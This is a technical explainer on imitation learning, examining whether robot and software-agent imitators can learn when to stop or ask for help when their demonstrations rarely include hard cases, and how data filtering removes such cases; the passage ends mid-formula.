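# Learning from demonstrations that rarely include the hard cases

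## Imitation, deferral and the limits of a set of demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of somebody doing it. Each recording is a *demonstration*, and the person or system recorded is the *expert*. Engineers use this approach when the right behaviour is easier to show than to specify, as with how firmly to grip a wet cup or how to word a helpful answer. The resulting model, the *imitator*, also has to handle cases that nobody recorded.

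Experts sometimes stop or ask for help instead of carrying on with a task. A packer who finds a crushed carton sets it aside, and a junior doctor with a puzzling patient calls a senior one. Most sets of demonstrations include few such cases, and some include none. Can a system that learned mainly from routine cases still learn to stop or ask for help when it should, and if so, from what?

### Behaviour cloning

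A worker steers a box-packing robot arm by remote control through a few thousand packings. Many times a second, a computer records the camera and joint-sensor readings and the movement the worker commands. Each record pairs a situation $s$ with an expert action $a$. Behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation method, applies ordinary supervised learning to these pairs, with the situation as input and the action as the correct output. Training produces a *policy*, the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. The policy is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that it gives to action $a$ in situation $s$.

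With $N$ recorded pairs, and $\theta$ for the policy's adjustable parameters, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

If the policy gives probability 0.9 to the movement the worker made, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. So the average falls as the policy gives more probability to the expert's actions. The logarithm turns a product into a sum, so minimising this average also makes the whole record as probable as possible under the policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) derives this result. For movements that vary continuously, such as joint angles, engineers often instead use the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) gives both versions for a robot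 that drives among pedestrians.

The loss formula has one term for each recorded pair, so a situation that nobody recorded contributes nothing to it. The policy still returns an action in that situation, but the action is a by-product of fitting the recorded pairs. The loss also has no term for how the packing turned out. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that a low imitation error does not guarantee success at the task. Success also depends on *coverage*, the range of situations for which the demonstrations show what to do, and an arm's own small errors can take it outside that range.

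In its account of the model π*0.6, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) reports that cloning demonstrations alone easily gets a robot to succeed about half the time, but that reliable success is much harder to reach. One of the robot's tasks was assembling boxes for a chocolate factory, where the flattened boxes sometimes stuck together. When they did, the robot picked up several at once and had to put the extras back.

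*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Siemens team ran something close to the imagined packing arm on a real factory floor. The team collected 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of data, of a two-armed robot putting a transparent bag of accessories into a carton. In 242 of them, the operator showed a recovery, for example from a failed grasp or from picking up two bags at once. The final success rates fell short of the team's expectations. The team mentions handing control to a human in the middle of a run only as a future improvement, as a better way to collect recovery data.

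### Forms of deferral

*Deferral* is any choice not to go ahead alone. The packing arm can halt with the box half full, hand the box over to a person who finishes the job, or ask which of two cables the customer ordered and carry on once it has the reply. In question answering, deferral is usually called *abstention*, where the system declines to answer or points out that the question has no answer as posed.

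*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the mathematics of the simplest case to work from 1970 and writes the model as a function that returns either its prediction $h(x)$ or a rejection symbol $\varnothing$. The symbol leaves open what happens next. *Learning to defer*, a neighbouring line of research, usually sends the case to a human expert and explicitly models how well that expert performs, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains. The benefit of deferring depends on how well the recipient can handle the particular case. Some systems hardly have a recipient. In the clinical language models that *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* evaluates, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaces any output that the supervising rules block or escalate.

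A system that asks a human for information keeps control, unlike one that hands over the decision. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws this distinction for language-model agents, which are models that act through software tools. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which the outcome depends on which of these the system does. The correct label depends on two features, but the machine sees only one and the human sees only the other, so neither can work out the label alone. Even a dispatcher that always picks whichever of the two happens to be right is limited, because a handover doesn't give the machine the human's information.

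*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a pause for agents that edit records or move money. The pause blocks the next action without ending the task. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" should find out which Sarah, how much and why. If it can't confirm that an earlier step worked, it should run one limited check and hand off if the check fails. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that deferral helps most before an irreversible step. If a packing arm calls for help only after taping the box shut, much of the benefit is lost. *AgentAbstain* (2026) separates reasons to pause that an agent could detect before it calls any tool from those that emerge only during the work.

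### What "the edge of the demonstrations" can mean

The natural rule that an imitator should defer at the edge of its demonstrations is ambiguous. "The edge" could mean that a case is new, that the imitator lacks the competence to handle it, or that information is missing, and these do not always occur together.

*Novelty* means that nothing much like the situation occurs in the training record. *Competence* is the chance that a given policy, starting from that situation, finishes the job properly. *Missing information* is whatever the right action depends on that is absent from $s$, which contains only what the sensors deliver. If two states of the world produce the same $s$ but require different actions, no policy that reads only $s$ can be right in both, however much data its makers collect, and neither can an expert who sees only the same camera feed.

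Suppose the arm learned on intact brown boxes:

| Box on the belt | New to the record? | Can the policy pack it? | Do the sensors show enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, otherwise ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown, with a stiff flap that often slips from the gripper | No | Often not | Yes |
| Brown, with a torn base that shows as a thin dark line | Barely, to judge by the image | No | Yes |
| Brown, with a tear hidden on the underside | No, to judge by the image | No | No |

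The blue box stands out the most of the four, but it is the only harmless one. A system that deferred based on how strange the picture looked would call a person for the blue box and pack the torn ones.

Hendrickx and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, between novelty and what they call ambiguity. Ambiguity covers both a model too simple to represent the true relationship and input features that don't determine the answer. They note that more training data fixes neither. Separating these two kinds of ambiguity helps with deferral because the useful response differs. If a fact is missing, another camera angle or a question can supply it, but if the policy can't do the job, someone else has to do it.

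Tests on robot policies confirm that a policy can perform well under some unfamiliar conditions and fail under others. In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested the policy π0 on simulated tasks, keeping each task the same but changing one feature of the scene at a time to take the policy outside its training conditions. It succeeded 94% of the time under the original conditions, about 79% with new lighting or a new background, 16% with a changed camera view, and 7% when the arm started from a different position. The effect of a given change also depends on the policy. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues (2025) found that under new lighting, OpenVLA succeeded 8% of the time and a variant of it, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 89% of the time.

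Zhang and colleagues observe that runs also fail frequently in familiar set-ups, because an object slips, something blocks the camera's view, or small control errors accumulate. They therefore label test runs by outcome rather than unfamiliarity, counting a run as needing intervention only if it failed. This correction is sensible, but it treats a run that succeeded by luck as one that needed no help. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) still uses novelty, but looks for unfamiliar observations of a kind likely to hurt performance. It computes a novelty score, which rises as a situation looks less like the training data, from the policy's internal encoding of the scene.

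The Siemens robot sometimes lacked the information it needed. In 65% of its failed episodes in two unconstrained trials, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, partly because small parts could be hidden under the instruction manual. Zhu and colleagues attribute a large proportion of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the relevant objects. More demonstrations recorded with the same cameras would not have shown the hidden parts. The researchers propose adding a view from the second arm's camera.

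Not every reason to defer fits this division. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) lists five reasons for a household robot to abstain from answering a question, and one is that the question presupposes something false. If someone asks which drawer holds the red mug in a kitchen that has no red mug, the robot may have all the information it needs, and abstaining is still the competent response.

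### Missed deferral and over-deferral

A system can get deferral wrong in two ways. A *missed deferral* is going ahead when it should have deferred, and an *over-deferral* is deferring on a case it could have handled.

Missed deferrals are frequent in current robot planners. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out in the scene shown. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which is built for robot planning, abstained on 16.5%. But every instruction in the set called for abstention, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%.

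That robot would also be useless. An intensive-care study, *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, shows how quickly caution can increase the work left to people. The study used a confidence threshold that guaranteed a limit on the error rate among predictions issued without review. When predicting death with a 10% limit, the system could issue predictions without review in 86% to 97% of cases. When predicting a prolonged stay, the main model could do so in only 15% of cases on average, even with a 20% limit. Clinicians would have had to handle the rest. Deferring too often can also reduce safety, because people respond less to alerts when most of them are of little value. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* discusses this problem as alert fatigue.

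With a given detector, catching more failures generally means raising more false alarms. At one threshold, Zhang and colleagues' failure alarm caught 78.9% of failing runs and went off in 9.0% of successful ones. A more sensitive threshold caught 85.5% and went off in 14.5%. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even at the less sensitive threshold. If its rates carried over to a policy that succeeds 94% of the time, the alarm would catch 47 of the 60 failures in a thousand runs but also interrupt about 85 successful runs, so nearly two in three alarms would be false.

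How many needless alarms are worth accepting depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that going ahead would be a mistake, $c_{\text{err}}$ the cost of that mistake and $c_{\text{ask}}$ the cost of interrupting someone whose answer would prevent it. Asking is then the cheaper choice whenever

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{c_{\text{err}}}.$$

If spoiling an order is fifty times as bad as interrupting someone, the arm should ask once the chance of a mistake passes 2%. *PACT* (2026), a method for robots that assist people, accounts for both harms during training. The behaviour-cloning loss measures only agreement with the expert, so a wrong movement that spoils an order adds no more to it than a harmless deviation that the policy gave the same probability.

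### Three bodies of evidence

The evidence on whether imitators can learn to defer comes from robotics, clinical decision support and language-model fine-tuning. In robotics, a failure is often visible within seconds, and engineers can record more demonstrations afterwards. Clinical decision support software, which recommends diagnoses or treatments, learns from the records of patients who were under clinicians' care, so the clinicians' interventions shaped the data. In language-model fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example answers, deferral is text that a demonstration can include or leave out.

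In all three fields, many studies test finished systems, as *The Yes-Man Syndrome* does, and such a test can't show why a system failed to defer. Its training data may have held few examples of an expert declining, though Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put much of the blame on human raters who prefer confident, completed work and on benchmarks that give no credit for a justified pause. Or the model may have misread the picture. To show that the demonstrations caused the failure, somebody has to train two imitators that differ only in how often their experts deferred, and then test both on the same hard cases.

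## How hard cases drop out of the record

Suppose the worker steering the packing arm finds a carton with a torn base, stops the arm and calls a colleague. An imitator can learn from this only if the recorder was running, the file includes the stop and some sign of why it happened, and nobody deletes the episode before training. Data pipelines lose cases at each point, usually for sensible reasons.

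### Before and during recording

Hard cases are rare to begin with. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the self-driving company Waymo for unusual situations, such as animals or furniture in the road. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. If torn cartons appeared in 0.03% of packings, 3,000 recorded packings would include about one on average, with a 41% chance of none.

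Hard cases are even rarer when the demonstrator is skilled. An operator who always grips a carton in the right place never shows how to recover from a bad grip, which the less accurate imitator will need to do. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 such failure states by letting robot policies fail on their own in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. On one group of tasks, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.6% of the time from the ordinary starting positions and 15.6% from the failure states.

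The people who collect data also choose what to attempt. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that 50 collectors recorded with robot arms in homes, offices and laboratories. Each collector listed the tasks that could be done in a scene, and the software picked from the list at random so that nobody could favour the easy ones. But a task that was impossible in that scene would be unlikely to get onto the list. Crowd workers wrote the instructions afterwards to fit what the robot had done, so none of them could be an instruction that the operator refused or had to ask about.

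Recordings often contain no examples of stopping. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They point out that each demonstration for such a policy begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, so holding still is never the correct action in a sample.

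How a team counts stopped attempts can change how successful the expert appears. For *FailPoint-X* (2026), human operators tried to rescue simulated runs that a robot policy had botched. They succeeded in 88.8% of attempts if an operator's stop or a time-out counts as a failure, and in 99.8% if stops are excluded. The stopped attempts, roughly one in nine, account for the gap. Some may have been false starts, but training an imitator only on completed rescues would leave out all of them, including any in which the operator was right to give up.

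Operators delete some failed attempts while recording, so these never enter the dataset. In LeRobot, a software library for robot learning, pressing the left arrow key during recording deletes the current episode and starts it again, according to Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet*. Unless the operator keeps a separate tally, nobody can later find out how many attempts were deleted.

### Cleaning robot data

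Even when failed episodes are recorded, researchers often delete them before training. For its LIBERO training data, *OpenVLA* (2024) replayed all 2,000 human demonstrations in the simulator and deleted the 307 that didn't complete the task. The filter removed the largest share from the group of long tasks, 24%, compared with between 9% and 14% from each of the other three groups. A failed replay doesn't prove that the operator failed, because a replay only repeats the recorded commands, and a small difference in how the gripper meets an object can change the result.

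Other projects have adopted this filter. *PrimitiveVLA* (2026) applies it to drop unsuccessful attempts and "redundant segments". *ACoT-VLA* (2026) lists LIBERO as having 1,693 episodes, exactly the number left after OpenVLA's 307 deletions, so the filtered copy now seems to be treated as the original.

DROID's collectors marked roughly 16,000 attempts, about one in six, as "not successful". Khazatsky and colleagues released these attempts but don't count them in the dataset's stated size of 76,000 episodes. Users of the data can still drop them, as *MolmoAct2* (2026) does. Its version of DROID has 74,604 episodes, all successful, and keeps only stretches of movement lasting at least a second. Inspectors for *RoboMIND* (2024) similarly removed about 5,000 failed runs from the main dataset, sorted them by type and released them separately, including one in which the gripper opens unexpectedly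 and drops a carrot.

Pauses go too. OpenVLA's team removed every "no-op", a step in which the arm barely moves and the gripper doesn't change. Without this step, they found, the policy copies the pauses and freezes indefinitely. *Practice Makes Policies* (2026) describes a robot that waits while a vision-language model reasons about what to do, and deletes the frames recorded during the wait. With $\mathbf{j}_t$ for the joint positions at frame $t$, a frame goes if

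$$\|\mathbf{j}_{t+1}-\mathbf{j}_t\|_\infty < 0.001,$$

that is, if no joint moves by as much as 0.001 before the next frame. A rule like this has no way to separate dawdling from waiting for help. If the worker halts the arm over the torn carton for half a minute until a colleague arrives, the whole half-minute meets the condition.

Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, found that pauses in expert data tend to come just before difficult, high-precision movements. When they trained a two-armed robot on unfiltered demonstrations in simulation, it got stuck idling in 84.9% of its failed episodes. Removing small actions and having the robot make more movements between observations cut this to 3.5% but often lowered overall success. Because they made both changes at once, removing small actions may not fully explain the lower success, though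 they suspect those actions were needed for precision. Copying pauses is not the only cause of idling, since a real robot hand idled in 90% of its failures even though its training data had no pauses.

Another filter uses the existing policy's training loss. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) generates new demonstrations with a program and excludes those on which this loss is unusually high. This removes data that would disrupt fine-tuning, but it may also discard the demonstrations that differ most from what the policy already does.

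### Success filters for software agents

Language-model agents that repair software often learn by *rejection sampling fine-tuning*. A model attempts many tasks, an automatic check discards the failed runs, and training continues on the rest. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, report the numbers at each step. They started with the 21,336 tasks of *SWE-rebench* (2025), each built around a written report of a software problem, and kept 7,249. The tasks they removed included some with unclear descriptions and some whose tests would require the agent to guess a particular name. In both cases, a careful programmer would ask the person who reported the problem for clarification.

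The model then attempted each remaining task ten times, and Golubev and colleagues kept the 6,548 runs whose code passed the tests, about 9% of the total. The agent could run commands, search and edit files, and submit its work, but it had no tool for asking a question. If it had explained that the report was ambiguous and left the code alone, the filter would have dropped the run for failing the tests.

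Other pipelines are less strict but work the same way. *Marathoner* (2026) had a model attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs and kept the 40,820 successful runs, about 26% of the total. *SWE-smith* (2025) also trains only on runs that solved the task, which discards about 61% of all runs, according to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026).

Filtering runs before fine-tuning can prevent a large drop in performance. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a model's average score across five benchmarks fell from 0.405 to 0.205 after fine-tuning on unfiltered runs, but rose to 0.421 when it was fine-tuned on filtered ones instead. But an all-or-nothing check discards runs that stop to ask a justified question along with those that produce broken code. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if the justified stops were put back. Conversational training data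 can similarly lose whole types of prompt when annotators skip the unclear ones.

### What the learner is missing

These steps lose four different things, which the torn carton can illustrate.

| Missing from the file | What the imitator is left with | Would better recording help? |
|---|---|---|
| The situation: no torn carton appears | Whatever action results from fitting intact cartons | Only if somebody meets a torn carton while the recorder is running |
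| The deferral: torn cartons appear, but only the ones the worker packed | Evidence that experts always pack torn cartons | Yes, if recording continues through the stop and labels it as an action |
| The reason: the arm halts and nothing shows why | A halt that it may link to the wrong feature of the scene | Partly, because the policy also needs sensors that can detect the tear |
| The outcome: the file omits what happened next | No sign of which actions were risky | Yes for what happened, but not for what would have happened otherwise |

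Omitting an expert's deferrals can do more harm than omitting a situation entirely, because it misrepresents how the expert behaves. Suppose the worker meets ten torn cartons, patches and packs six, and hands over four. If a success filter removes the four handovers, the record shows the worker packing every torn carton. More data from the same pipeline would reinforce that false impression.

Jang and colleagues tested the effect of restoring a deferral action to the training data. They fine-tuned the robot policy GR00T N1.7 on 200 LIBERO demonstrations, once with the original data and three times with a modified version. In the modified version, they replaced the instruction in 15% of training samples with blank, vague or random text and made holding still the correct action. Nothing else changed, so any difference beyond chance variation between training runs came from the modified samples.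 The policy trained on the original data started moving in every test with an empty instruction. The three policies trained on the modified data never completed a task when the input specified none, but only one reliably kept the arm in place. All three still failed to hold back when the instruction named an absent object or an impossible action. The modified samples had included no well-formed requests that the robot couldn't carry out.

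Missing reasons are harder to restore. The packer may stop because the base gives way under their hand, which no camera records. In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) address a version of this problem in customer-service agents, where the demonstrator may use an order number that the learner never sees. They train on an action only if its identifiers appear earlier in the history the agent can see. This avoids teaching the agent to guess, but it doesn't supply the missing fact. Sometimes part of the reason is already recorded. *SWE-rebench* keeps unclear tasks and gives every task a model-generated clarity label. A developer who wanted examples of when to ask could therefore start with the tasks that Golubev and colleagues removed.

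Outcomes are the easiest to keep in the record. The robot maker AGIBOT labels 98,159 stretches of work in one part of its 2026 dataset by whether the robot completed them, and marks 5,795 stretches as being in an error state and 10,684 as involving human intervention. But no one can label how the torn carton would have fared if the worker had packed it. This gap is most serious in medicine, where treating a patient hides what would have happened without treatment.

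### Mistakes and retries that stay in

Cleaning is far from complete. Human demonstrations often contain poor grasps, misaligned objects and second attempts, and Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use them as training signals. For 30 demonstrations per task, annotators mark the moment at which each correction begins. A model $V$ then learns to estimate how far along the task is, on the assumption that progress falls before that moment and rises after it. For a pair of moments in which $h^+$ should score higher than $h^-$, the loss is

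$$-w \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+)-V(h^-)}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $T$ sets how sharp the comparison is, and the weight $w$ shrinks with distance from the marked moment. The loss falls as $V$ puts the pair further apart in the right order.

The estimates decide how much each short chunk of movement counts in behaviour cloning. If $g$ is the progress that $V$ predicts over a chunk, and $\mu$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of such gains in the dataset, the chunk's weight is essentially

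$$\alpha = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{g-(\mu-2d)}{4d},\,0,\,1\right).$$

An average chunk gets a weight of 0.5, and a chunk two standard deviations below average gets zero. A fumble therefore gets little weight, and the correction after it gets more.

On four real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, plain cloning of the mixed demonstrations succeeded 41% of the time. Weighting by a progress estimate that ignores retries raised this to 63%, and Qin and colleagues' weighting raised it to 80%. All three policies learned from the same recordings, so the gain came from the weighting. Qin and colleagues didn't compare this with deleting the flawed episodes, so it's unclear how much of the 80% depends on keeping the retries.

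Slinko and colleagues did make that comparison, for software agents. An agent trained on 5,000 successful runs solved 30.9% of the tasks in a standard benchmark. Adding 5,000 failed runs lowered this to 28.5%. The figure rose to 32.2% when a second model picked out the harmful steps in the failed runs, and the agent saw those steps as context but was not trained to copy them. That is a small gain over training on successes alone, and it took twice as many runs. The second model also caught only 28% of the steps that people had marked as harmful.

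Retries are scarce in agent data that has already passed a filter. Hu and colleagues found that only 10.0% of 34,772 candidate runs included a usable decision after a real error. Deliberately collecting more retries doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Liu and colleagues had four people record 3,184 recoveries from robot failures and added these to the training data. On the hardest group of tasks for each policy, the recovery rate rose from 5.7% to 11.6% for one policy and from 15.6% to 17.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. Elsewhere the gains ranged from 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points.

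In *CCDP*, Razmjoo, Calinon and colleagues try to do without recorded failures. After a failed action, their method steers the policy towards different actions from the successful demonstrations. It needs a separate signal that the action failed, and it assumes that a workable alternative exists. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption by defining failure states as only those from which the robot can still finish the task. Neither the method nor the definition covers a carton that nobody should pack.

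## What imitation training teaches about deferral

Even if a team fixes its pipeline to keep and label every instance of the worker stopping the packing arm, the imitator may still not learn when to stop, because the training loss gives rare stops very little weight and the worker's reasons for stopping aren't always the right ones for the imitator.

### Twenty stops in half a million steps

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 packings of 50 steps each, the worker stops to call a colleague in 20 packings, once each. A policy that never stops but copies every other step would agree with the worker on 499,980 of 500,000 steps, or 99.996%. Overall accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of whether a policy has learned to stop.

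Behaviour cloning often minimises the log loss instead of counting mismatches, and a policy that gives stopping a probability of exactly zero has an infinite log loss on the recorded stops. A tiny probability is enough to avoid this. If the policy can't tell those 20 steps from the others, its best option is to give stopping the same probability everywhere, equal to its frequency in the record, $q = 20/500{,}000 = 0.00004$. The choice between stopping and carrying on then adds an average of

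$$-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)\approx 0.00045$$

to the loss at each step. Learning to recognise all 20 stops would save at most that much. Raising the probability of the worker's ordinary movements from 0.9 to 0.9004 would save about the same.

Such a policy never stops if it always takes its most probable action. If it samples actions according to their probabilities, it stops about once in 500 packings, as often as the worker did, but at arbitrary moments.

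Rarity alone need not lead to this. Suppose that a red jam lamp was on, visible to the camera, in eight of the 20 stops and off at every other step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a learner that can tell every situation apart. When it minimises the log loss, this learner reproduces the expert's mix of actions in each recorded situation. The worker stopped at all eight steps with the lamp on, so the learner stops too, however many other steps the record contains. A neural network has to learn to pick out the lamp from eight images and might fail, but doing so would lower the loss.

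A weak cue is a bigger problem. Suppose the eight stops were for torn bases that show as a thin dark line, and 792 sound cartons have a printed line that looks the same. The worker stopped for 1% of the cartons with a line, so the policy assigns a 1% probability to stopping when it sees a line. If it takes the most probable action, it packs all 800.

### Kinds of stop that never appeared

Say the other 12 stops each had a cause that occurred only once, such as a leaking bottle or a glove left in the carton. How likely is it that the next case that calls for a stop will be of a kind missing from the record? Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*. The usual estimate goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). It divides the number of kinds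 seen exactly once, $\Phi_1$, by the number of observations, $n$:

$$\hat M_0=\frac{\Phi_1}{n}=\frac{12}{20}=60\%.$$

For 12 of the 20 stops, none of the other 19 is of the same kind, which helps explain why this works.

Recording more packings helps only slowly. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new kinds would turn up if the team doubled its data: $\Phi_1-\Phi_2+\Phi_3-\cdots$, where $\Phi_k$ is the number of kinds seen exactly $k$ times. Here 12 kinds were seen once and one kind was seen eight times, so the estimate is $12-1=11$. Another 10,000 packings would therefore add roughly 20 stops and 11 new kinds.

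Both estimates assume that the stops are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That assumption would fail if the carton supplier changed or if an operator deleted the messiest episodes, and the deletions would probably make the 60% too low. The 60% estimate also depends on how somebody sorts the stops into kinds. If two of the one-off causes count as the same kind, it falls to 50%. If all 20 stops count as "damaged goods", it falls to zero. The sorting should match how the imitator generalises, which nobody knows in advance.

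Twenty stops is also a small sample. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, put the worst-case mean squared error at about $0.618/n$ for large samples, which at $n=20$ would mean a typical error of up to 18 percentage points. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50% when one-off kinds dominate, but with their settings it would lower the 60% estimate in this example by at most 0.3 percentage points. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that without some assumption about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass is sure to become accurate in relative terms, even as data accumulate.

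### Situations with no demonstration

If a carton arrives soaked in oil and the demonstrations included nothing like it, the loss gives the learner no guidance. In Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues' worst-case analysis, a learner in a state that the demonstrations never visited is "essentially forced to play an arbitrary policy".

Real networks seem to be less arbitrary than that. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The outputs tended to drift towards one constant answer, close to the best answer for a model that ignores its input:

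$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct output for example $i$. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, which left the network's built-in constants to determine the output. There were exceptions, including inputs altered on purpose to fool the model.

For the packing record, the constant answer under the log loss is the overall frequency of each action, which gives stopping a probability of 0.00004. If the arm's policy behaves like these models, it will act more as it would in an average packing step as cartons get stranger. Under a squared-distance loss, the constant answer is the average recorded movement, which might be close to no movement, so the arm could slow to a halt without calling anyone.

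A network's default can also be to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained some of their models to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignored its input would predict −3.5 for any guess and 0 for abstaining, so a model that drifts towards these constant predictions will abstain. But this requires an abstain output and a loss that reflects how bad mistakes are, and plain behaviour cloning often has neither.

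A policy with no stop output has to act even when it is very uncertain, because its probabilities over the available movements add up to one. If it gives four movements 25% each, the arm still makes one of them. Adding a stop output helps only if some demonstrations use it, because training otherwise pushes its probability towards zero. Jang and colleagues' modified samples provided such demonstrations for holding still. A language model can always output "I don't know", but fine-tuning it on answers to unfamiliar questions can teach it to guess instead.

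### Stops with unrecorded reasons

Say the worker stops on feeling the base give way in 20 of 2,000 cartons that all look alike on camera. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that the best imitator then averages the expert's behaviour over everything it can't tell apart:

$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{expert}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\right].$$

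Here $S$ is the full state of the world and $f(S)$ is the part the imitator observes. The imitator assigns a 1% probability to stopping at each of the 2,000 cartons. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, it stops at the right rate but catches any given weak base only one time in a hundred.

An expert who knows more than the imitator also has no need for actions that would help the imitator. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a door puzzle. In the four-door version, one door opens with a fixed code and always earns 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points, and their positions change every round. An expert who knows what is behind the doors always opens the one that earns 2. An imitator who doesn't know learns to choose among the three at random, and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It would do better to enter the code, but the expert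 never demonstrates that. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about exploration in general. For example, a packer who already knows what is wrong doesn't explore by asking a question or tilting the carton for a second look.

The imitator may also learn to stop in response to the wrong cue. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) recounts the standard example from driving. The driver brakes for a hazard, which turns on a dashboard light, and the imitator learns to brake when the light is already on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) proposed a remedy for such mistakes but validated it only in simplified synthetic settings.

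*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) explains a common version of the problem, in which the false cue is the expert's own previous action. Suppose a recording at ten frames a second includes a 30-second wait for a colleague. A policy that repeats its last action gets 299 of the 300 still frames right and misses only the first, in which the worker decided to stop. Once the arm is still, the policy may never move it again. This could be part of why OpenVLA froze when its training data included pauses.

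*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a remedy for driving networks, which is to hide the vehicle's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network has to use other cues. This can work for a stop with a visible cause, but not for the weak bases, because the recording contains no other cue.

### Small errors that lead off the record

A policy that has learned every recorded stop still makes small errors elsewhere, and one error can put it in a situation that the worker never got into. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

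$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\epsilon.$$

$J$ is the total expected cost over $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, and $\epsilon$ is the imitator's error rate in the situations the expert visits. The imitator makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it can incur a cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1 $ remaining steps, counting step $t$. Multiplying that cost by the probability and summing over $t$ gives an expected cost of at most $T^2\epsilon$.

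With 50 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the sum comes to about 1.25 lost steps per packing, compared with 0.05 if each error affected only its own step. About 4.9% of packings contain at least one error, so in 10,000 packings the imitator could leave the recorded situations about 490 times, whereas the worker needed help 20 times. To address this, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which has the expert label the situations the imitator actually reaches.

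In later theoretical work, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues constructed problems in which no learner can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. But they also pointed out that behaviour cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how badly a policy with a given error rate can perform, but not that cloning would produce such a policy.

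Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a more favourable bound for cloning with the log loss. It applies when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the set $\Pi$ of candidate policies includes the expert's. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

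$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

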